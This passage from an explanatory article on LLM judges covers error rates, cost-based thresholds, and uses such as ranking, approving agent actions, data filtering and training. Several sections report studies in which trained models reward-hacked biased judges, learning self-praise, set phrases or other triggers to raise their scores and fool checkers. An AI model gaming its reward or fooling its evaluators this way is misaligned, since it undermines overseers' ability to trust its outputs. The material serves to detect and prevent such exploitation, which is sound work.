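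The effect also compounds, because each update changes the answers the model writes next. For example, suppose 5% of answers sound overconfident, and each update raises the odds of an overconfident answer by 2%. After 100 updates, 28% of answers would sound overconfident, and after 200 updates, 73% would.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with biases they controlled. One judge scored the quality of each answer, and another added a bonus if the answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in eight runs, one for each combination of a bonus and a task (general instructions or medical questions).

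The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, and this became clear after 68 to 478 training steps. From then on, the total reward kept rising while the quality score stalled or fell. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common within the next 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format, which was hard for the small model to produce.

The table shows the models' scores on separate benchmarks for the two tasks.

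| Training | Instruction following | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a fixed format | 27.3 | Not exploited |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | Not exploited | 43.2 |

Self-praise resembles the claims of quality or checking that can accompany a confident answer. It did the most damage but took the longest to emerge, after 478 steps on general instructions and 460 on medical questions, so a short test run could have missed it. Early in training on general instructions, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, so the reward for quality initially discouraged it.

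The bonus was large, adding 0.5 to the score when the researchers counted any answer with a quality score above 0.5 as a success. With a bonus of 0.3, the exploited features spread at about the same speed once the model had found them. The experiment doesn't show how small a bias must be for the model not to learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi also note that the study rests on a single set of runs.

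These results make a style bias more worrying in training than in a one-off test. Strong judges rarely prefer a well-formatted wrong answer to a plainly formatted correct one, but style can decide between answers of similar quality. When one model answers the same question eight times, many of its answers may be close enough in quality for style to decide between them.

### Why measured error rates go out of date

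A judge's false acceptance rate is an average over the bad answers in the test. If the model starts to write different bad answers, the rate can change even though the judge stays the same.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers, whether or not they contain a certain trigger. It accepts 10% of bad answers without the trigger and 90% of bad answers with it.

| Share of bad answers with the trigger | False acceptance rate | J |
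|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 0.78 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.16 |

A developer who measured the judge before training would find a J of 0.78 and expect the model to learn well. But once most bad answers contained the trigger, the judge could hardly distinguish them from good ones.

Egashira and colleagues observed that when their checker accepted near misses, its false acceptance rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. The rate of systematic false rejections can also fall during training, as it did when the model switched to Chinese.

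Evidence from language-model judges is thinner. Plesner and colleagues replaced the programming tests with a judge that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score reached 0.871 and ended at 0.869. Each result comes from a single run, and the judge's reward and the true score were measured on different problems. The researchers did not identify a specific trigger in the 4-billion-parameter judge.

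Gupta and Joshi describe a clearer case with medical answers. Among the criteria that a weak judge newly credited, the share that the answers had not met rose from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend. False acceptances from the incomplete programming tests also did not increase over 800 training steps.

A judge's error rates could also change without a trigger, because a better model may make mistakes that are harder to spot. The survey's main evidence is the test mentioned earlier, in which a judge caught far fewer of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weak model's. That test compared different models rather than one model over the course of training, so it only suggests what might happen.

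### Catching exploitation during training

Checking some answers with a trusted method can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. When they used the exact checker once every 10 steps, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

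Developers can also train the judge to reject known triggers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, this reduced the average number of false acceptances during a run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses caused by them. But when the researchers searched for new triggers, they found some that the improved judge accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

Another way to detect exploitation is to compare the model's answers from early and late in training. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that does this without access to the separate quality score. It detected exploitation in all six affected runs, and its estimates of when exploitation began were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six.

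A stronger language-model judge isn't always a safe check. In another study in the survey, models trained against judges that reasoned before giving a verdict learned to fool the separate judge the researchers treated as the gold standard. The models won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark with answers that exploited its weaknesses.

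## How should one choose which errors to tolerate?

The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common bad answers are. The more harm a false acceptance does compared with a false rejection, the surer a developer should be that an answer is good before accepting it. When ranking models, a developer can tolerate errors that affect every model equally. A release check can tolerate many false rejections but few false acceptances, and training can tolerate random errors but not ones the model can learn to trigger. Before choosing, the developer has to measure how often the judge makes each error.

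### How many labels does it take?

Suppose a developer wants to estimate a judge's specificity to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. In the worst case, when the true figure is 50%, this takes

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

bad answers. If 7.5% of answers are bad, as in the programming feedback, people would have to label about 1,280 random answers to find 96 bad ones. The other 1,184 would measure sensitivity to within 3 points, far more precisely than the developer needs.

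Building a test set with about 100 good and 100 bad answers takes less work. The bad answers can be made by planting errors, as Chen and colleagues did by recommending restaurants that broke one requirement. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, so the set should also include failures from real use. If the test answers are similar to those in real use, the judge's two error rates should be about the same in both, but its accuracy won't be.

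A judge that makes no mistakes in a test may still make some later. If it rejects all n bad answers in the test, its false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a 95% limit known as the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs to test the judge on about 300 bad answers and have it reject them all.

The gold labels need checking too. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers that were supposed to follow a set of source passages. Some answers had adopted a planted false claim, and when a judge flagged an answer that had avoided it, the labels counted this as a false alarm. The researchers reviewed 25 of these cases by hand and confirmed none as false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had caught a different error, in 2 the label was wrong, and 1 was unclear. A developer who trusted the labels would have made this judge more lenient for no reason.

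Error rates are most useful when broken down by where the errors occur. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists. It credited 10.4% of the items that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five might remove more than a quarter of the errors. KR-20, a reliability statistic that needs no gold labels, was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the error-free gold verdicts, so it did not reveal the judge's leniency.

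### Tests that show what a judge responds to

Pairs that differ in one feature show whether that feature affects the verdict, as in Soumik's tests of markdown and length. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, combine several such tests into what they call a Judge Datasheet:

- Pairs with nothing to choose between, such as two empty answers or two identical ones. The share of these on which the judge still prefers one answer is its "dark current", named after the signal a light sensor gives in the dark.
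- Pairs of equally good answers that contain the same required points in different words, shown in both orders.
- A quality ladder, in which each answer contains every required point of the answer below it and one more.
- A stricter prompt, to see which verdicts turn into ties.

They tried the datasheet on three small open models, using ten tasks. The judges could declare a tie in every test.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
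|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two empty or identical answers | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Prefers one of two equally good answers | 100% | 99% | 26% |
| Prefers the same answer in both orders | 3% | 45% | 0% |
| Prefers the same position in both orders | 97% | 53% | 8% |

Llama and the smaller Qwen model look equally bad in the second row, but for different reasons. Llama's preferences came almost entirely from position, so swapping the order would cancel them in a ranking. Nearly half of the Qwen model's preferences came from the wording, and swapping the order would not cancel those.

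The stricter prompt told the largest model to declare a tie when answers differed only in wording or style. With this prompt, the model never chose between equally good answers. But when one answer contained one more required point than the other, it chose the better answer only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and ties accounted for the whole drop. When the better answer had five more points, the model still chose it every time. Whether the stricter prompt is an improvement depends on whether small differences matter for the task.

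The paper first concluded that prompting moves a judge's threshold but not its ability to tell answers apart. A revised version withdraws the claim that the threshold moved without any loss of that ability. The ladder is also artificial, because it defines quality as the number of required points.

### Agreement, stability and second opinions

*Reliability without Validity* proposes five checks before anyone deploys a judge:

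- Report agreement with gold labels after correcting for chance.
- Show each pair in both orders and measure the preference for one position.
- Run the judge at least three times on the same input.
- Use at least two benchmarks, one based on human preference and one on correctness.
- If the judge is very consistent, confirm that it isn't just consistently favoring one position.

The last check matters because a consistent judge can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency between runs of any judge in the study, 0.992, and also the strongest position bias. One benchmark isn't enough, since Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on human preference but 20th on correctness.

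The usual correction for chance is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The typical lenient judge of programming feedback agrees with the gold labels on 91% of comments. But a judge that accepted the same share of comments at random would agree on 88%, so the kappa is 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rates on that task give a similar kappa, 0.22, although it is too strict. Kappa can identify a weak judge, but it doesn't show whether the judge accepts or rejects too much.

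The paper overstates the effect of chance in its main example. It reports that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and attributes the gap to chance agreement of about one third. But that much chance agreement would only lower kappa to nearly 0.8. Most of the gap probably arises because the 85% excludes comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them.

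Google published similar advice in October 2026, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google recommends scoring the same output several times, comparing the judge with human experts on a chance-corrected measure of agreement, and using several judges. Each judge can score one criterion, or two or more models can score the same output. Google suggests that comparing the models can reveal when evaluation is deteriorating, without immediate human review.

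That last suggestion works only for errors that the judges don't share, and Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This stops near-copies from dominating a vote.

### Setting the bar from the costs

Let q be the probability that an answer is good, given everything the judge has seen. Let C_FA be the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the answer costs (1 − q) × C_FA on average, because it does harm only if the answer is bad. Rejecting it costs q × C_FR. Accepting is cheaper when

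q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR).

If a false acceptance does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, the threshold for accepting an output is a 90% probability that it is correct. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%.

Two judges with the same bar may need different thresholds, because q also depends on the base rate. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula from signal detection theory. In the terms used here, it is

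β = (share of bad answers / share of good answers) × (C_FA / C_FR)

where β is how many times likelier the judge's evidence has to be for a good answer than for a bad one. When the evidence for good and bad answers is equally spread, the best threshold is c = ln(β) / d′. The table applies this to a judge with a d′ of 1.8, like the one in the opening example.

| Cost of a false acceptance compared with a false rejection | Share of good answers | Bar | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted |
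|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 60% | 10% | 99% | 71% |
| Equal | 60% | 50% | 87% | 25% |
| Nine times | 60% | 90% | 46% | 3% |
| Nine times | 90% | 90% | 82% | 18% |

In the third row, the policy with the lowest expected loss has the judge reject more than half of the good answers. In the last row the bar is the same, but good answers are so common that the judge can be much less strict.

Often a developer can't adjust a threshold and has to choose between existing judges. For 1,000 programming comments, of which 75 are invalid, the typical judge accepts about 56 invalid comments and rejects about 37 valid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts about 35 invalid comments and rejects about 150 valid ones. Showing students every comment would include all 75 invalid ones, and showing none would withhold all 925 valid ones. The best policy depends on how harmful it is to show an invalid comment, relative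 to withholding a valid one.

| Cost of showing an invalid comment compared with withholding a valid one | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 times | Show every comment, without a judge |
| 2 to 5 times | Use the typical lenient judge |
| 5 to 22 times | Use Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| More than 22 times | Show no comments |

Developers rarely know these costs exactly, but here they only need to know which range the ratio falls in.

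### Moving a judge's threshold

If a judge replies only "accept" or "reject", the developer hasn't chosen its threshold. If it gives a score instead, the developer can try each possible cutoff on labeled answers, add up the harm from the errors, and keep the cutoff with the least total harm. When the labeled set has a larger share of bad answers than real use does, the errors on good and bad answers must be weighted to match how common each type is in real use. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* advises refining a judge on human-labeled data and then testing it on new inputs. The chosen cutoff also needs testing on new inputs, because it will look better than it is on the data used to choose it.

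When a judge scores answers from 1 to 10, many can get the same score. Some providers reveal the probability the model gave to each possible score, and averaging over these probabilities can separate such answers. If the model gave 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the average is 7.4, which distinguishes the answer from one where it was nearly certain of a 7. *JudgeMoE* (2026), which combines the scores of several judges, achieved an average rank correlation of 0.26 with single scores and 0.37 when it added these averages. It recommends reporting the score range and how the score was obtained with any result.

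Replacing the judge means choosing the cutoff again, because a cutoff chosen for one judge may not suit another. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organization, had several models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 records of AI coding sessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more severe ratings than Claude Sonnet and Opus, so the same cutoff would trigger more alerts with Gemini.

Changing the instructions also moves the threshold, sometimes by accident. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges are more lenient when they check a rule as part of a larger set than when they check it alone. In one example, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and didn't suggest asking a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but not when given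 OpenAI's whole rulebook. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules, and asking for structured reasoning didn't reliably reduce it.

The simplest way to get an adjustable score is to ask the judge how confident it is, but this doesn't always work. In the restaurant experiment, Qwen3-Next-80B was almost equally confident in its wrongful rejections and its correct acceptances. The other two judges were less confident in their wrongful rejections. Gemma 3 27B reported an average confidence of 75.6 out of 100 for wrongful rejections and 91.3 for correct acceptances, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 66.1 and 79.8.

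Chen and colleagues conclude that a confidence cutoff couldn't fix Qwen's errors but might help with the others. Their comparison doesn't fully settle this, because a cutoff has to separate wrongful rejections from correct *rejections*, and a judge may be less confident whenever it rejects. A developer should compare the judge's confidence in wrongful and correct rejections before relying on it.

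### When is a stricter judge worth it?

Chen and colleagues weighed the harm from a judge's errors to decide whether it should see a detailed account of how the assistant checked its work. The account made the judges stricter. The table shows their calculation for 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, when the reviews didn't name the restaurants.

| | No account | Detailed account |
|---|---|---|
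| False acceptances | 7 | 0 |
| False rejections | 195 | 300 |
| Total cost if both errors cost 1 | 202 | 300 |
| Total cost if a false acceptance costs 15 | 300 | 300 |

Showing the account prevents 7 false acceptances but causes 105 false rejections. It is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is more than 105 / 7 = 15 times as bad as a false rejection.

This figure is less certain than it looks. The 7 comes from about 4 misses in 285 verdicts, and a true rate anywhere between 0.4% and 3.6% would be compatible with that. The break-even ratio could therefore be as low as 6 or as high as 55. It also depends on the base rate. In general,

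break-even ratio = (rise in false rejection rate / fall in false acceptance rate) × (share of good answers / share of bad answers)

If only one recommendation in ten were flawed, the ratio would be 15 × 9 = 135. Errors are probably less common than correct work in most workplaces, so 15 is likely too low. Labeling each review with the restaurant's name is still better than either policy.

### Ranking models

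When the goal is to rank models, a judge that is too strict or too lenient is tolerable if its error rates are equal across models, because the models stay in the right order. Errors that favor one model, such as self-preference or a preference for markdown when only some models use it, are not tolerable because they can change that order.

Using several judges reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences, but having all of them grade every answer is expensive. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, divide the variation in benchmark scores into parts due to the question, the particular answer and the judge, plus a remainder. Adding more questions or answers can't average out the judge's part. They therefore rotate the judges, so that with three judges and 300 questions, each judge grades 100. This takes 300 calls per model, as many as a single judge would need, and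 each judge's average leniency affects every model's score equally. They prove that rotation is the best way to use a fixed panel and a fixed number of calls, and rankings were steadier in their tests on two benchmarks.

Rotation balances the differences between judges but doesn't remove the biases they share. If all three judges favor markdown, models that use it will still gain in the ranking. Rotation also reduces self-preference without eliminating it. If one of three judges adds 6 points to its own company's model, rotation still leaves that model 2 points too high. Excluding each model's related judge would remove the 2 points, but the models would then face different panels, and a model whose panel lacked the strictest judge would gain an advantage.

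To find the intolerable errors, the developer has to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, or at least for those near the top. If this is too expensive, the developer can use controlled pairs to test whether the judge favors a style that some models use more than others.

### Approving a release or an action

When a judge decides whether an AI agent may delete files or send money, a false acceptance can do far more harm than a false rejection, which may only delay the work. Suppose it does 1,000 times as much harm. The judge should then accept an action only if it is at least 99.9% likely to be safe. Suppose also that one action in 1,000 is harmful. The judge's d′ is 2.6, roughly what Claude Opus 4.8 achieved in judging agents' success. The greater harm of false acceptances and the rarity of harmful actions cancel out, so β is about 1 and the best threshold favors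 neither acceptance nor rejection.

| Out of 100,000 actions | Harmful | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 10 | 90,230 |
| Judge blocks | 90 | 9,670 |

The judge stops 90% of the harm, but fewer than 1% of the actions it blocks are harmful. A developer who finds the 10 missed harmful actions unacceptable can't solve this by adjusting the threshold alone, because false rejections would soon overwhelm the system. Better remedies are to use a more capable judge, give it more evidence, or limit what the agent can do.

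A judge that approves work against many rules should probably check each important rule separately, given the leniency that Liao and colleagues found with large rulesets. Approval then becomes stricter, because the judge is stricter on each rule and has more chances to reject. If it wrongly found a violation of each rule in 1% of acceptable answers, and these errors were independent, 100 separate checks would reject 63% of acceptable answers. When separate and combined checks disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which verdict is correct, so the developer still needs gold labels for the rules that matter most.

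Testing a judge for this use requires enough serious failures for the rule of three to give a useful upper bound on its miss rate. The average detection rate over all failures isn't enough, since a judge could catch every obvious failure and miss every well-disguised one.

### Filtering data

When a developer uses a judge to select training examples from a large supply, false rejections usually do little harm. Suppose there are a million candidates, 60% of them good. The lenient judge in the opening example would keep 660,000, of which 18% would be bad. The stricter judge, with the same d′, would keep 460,000, of which 9% would be bad. A developer who needs only 400,000 should choose the stricter judge.

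Discarding examples is harmless only if they resemble the ones that remain. In the test of hedging, Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of plain correct answers but only 48% of hedged ones. If a fifth of the correct answers in a collection were hedged, only about 11% of the correct answers it kept would be. The filtered training data would then contain hedged answers about half as often as it should. Developers can detect such losses by comparing the length, tone, topic and dialect of the good answers that the judge accepts and those it rejects.

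Netflix uses a judge to filter text before the public sees it. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026) describes a trial in which one model wrote short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and a judge checked several hundred thousand of them a week. Netflix discards doubtful explanations, which makes sense because a missing explanation does little harm and the generator can write another. People re-score about 300 items a week. If these were a random sample and 5% were bad, they would include only 15 bad explanations. That is enough to measure specificity to within about 25 points, so one week's sample could reveal a sudden failure but not a gradual drift.

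### Sending cases to people

A judge can also decide which cases a person should see. Suppose that a review costs h and the reviewer is always right. Review is then worthwhile when it costs less than both accepting and rejecting, which means that

h / C_FR < q < 1 − h / C_FA.

If a false acceptance has a loss of 9, a false rejection a loss of 1 and a review a loss of 0.3, the developer should reject answers with less than a 30% chance of being good, accept those above about 97%, and send the rest to a person. The range sent to a person shrinks as the loss from a review rises. It disappears at 0.9, because rejecting even the most doubtful answer then has the same expected loss as reviewing it.

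People disagree about how many false alarms such a system can handle. Some think a strict judge is safe because a reviewer will correct its mistakes. Others think too many false alarms will take up reviewers' time until they stop checking properly. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) gives an example from MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. Only 0.6% of the outputs its judges flagged as unsafe or unhelpful were real failures.

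MagicSchool changed the judge model for some checks, softened the instructions, and flagged a case only if it failed in every one of several runs. Confirmed false alarms fell by 99%, and 49% of the remaining flags were real failures. If no real failures were lost, 1,000 flags with 6 real failures would become about 12 flags with the same 6.

It's unclear whether the new system missed any real failures. Russell checked this with a synthetic set of severe failures, and the system caught all of them. But a rule that requires every run to agree is more likely to miss subtle failures. If each run has a 70% chance of flagging a subtle failure, three independent runs will all flag it only 34% of the time. A test of the new system should therefore include moderate failures as well as severe ones.

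The claim that reviewers stop checking has less support than the claim that false alarms waste their time. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which people detected signals with the help of an automated alert. People generally adjusted their thresholds too little when signals became rarer or errors more costly. If anything, this suggests that reviewers who see mostly good work would reject too much of it, rather than approve everything. In one experiment, people paid less attention to the evidence when the alert was highly accurate. These were laboratory tasks, so they provide little evidence about fatigue over months of work. A company can test its own reviewers by adding known failures to the queue and measuring how many they catch as the share of false alarms changes.

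Adding a person also helps less than one might expect. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and an alert, each with a d′ of 1, can reach about 1.3 together. If the alert's d′ is 2, adding the person raises it only to 2.06, and a person who trusts the alert too little will make the combination worse than the alert alone. The calculation assumes that the person and the alert rely on independent evidence. A reviewer who reads the judge's explanation first isn't relying on independent evidence, so the real benefit may be smaller.

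### Training against the judge

The cost rule assumes that the error rates stay the same after the developer sets the threshold, but they may change in training. A developer can tolerate random errors but should treat an exploitable error as serious even if it is rare.

Labeling random answers is a poor way to find such errors. If one answer in 1,000 contains the trigger, a developer would need about 3,000 random answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Searching for triggers directly is more efficient. For example, a developer can add claims that the work was checked, self-praise or unusual formats to bad answers and see which ones the judge accepts. New triggers can still emerge later, so the judge also needs regular comparison with a more trusted check.

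### Choosing by use

| Use | Errors it can tolerate | Errors it can't tolerate | Test that would reveal the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Leniency or strictness that is equal for all models; position bias, if each pair appears in both orders | Error rates that differ between models; self-preference; a taste for one model's style | Sensitivity and specificity for each model; pairs with the same content in different styles |
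| Approving a release or an action | False rejections, as long as the work can wait | False acceptances of serious failures | About 300 serious failures for each 1% limit, including disguised ones; important rules checked alone and together |
| Filtering data | Random false rejections, if data is plentiful | False rejections concentrated in one kind of good answer; too many false acceptances for the purpose | Comparison of accepted and rejected good answers; gold labels on a sample of accepted answers |
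| Sending cases to people | False alarms that reviewers have time to handle | Failures that never reach a reviewer; so many false alarms that reviewers miss real failures | Gold labels on a sample of unflagged cases; known failures placed in the review queue |
| Training a model | Random errors in either direction | False acceptances with a trigger the model can learn | A search for triggers before training; regular comparison with a trusted check during training |
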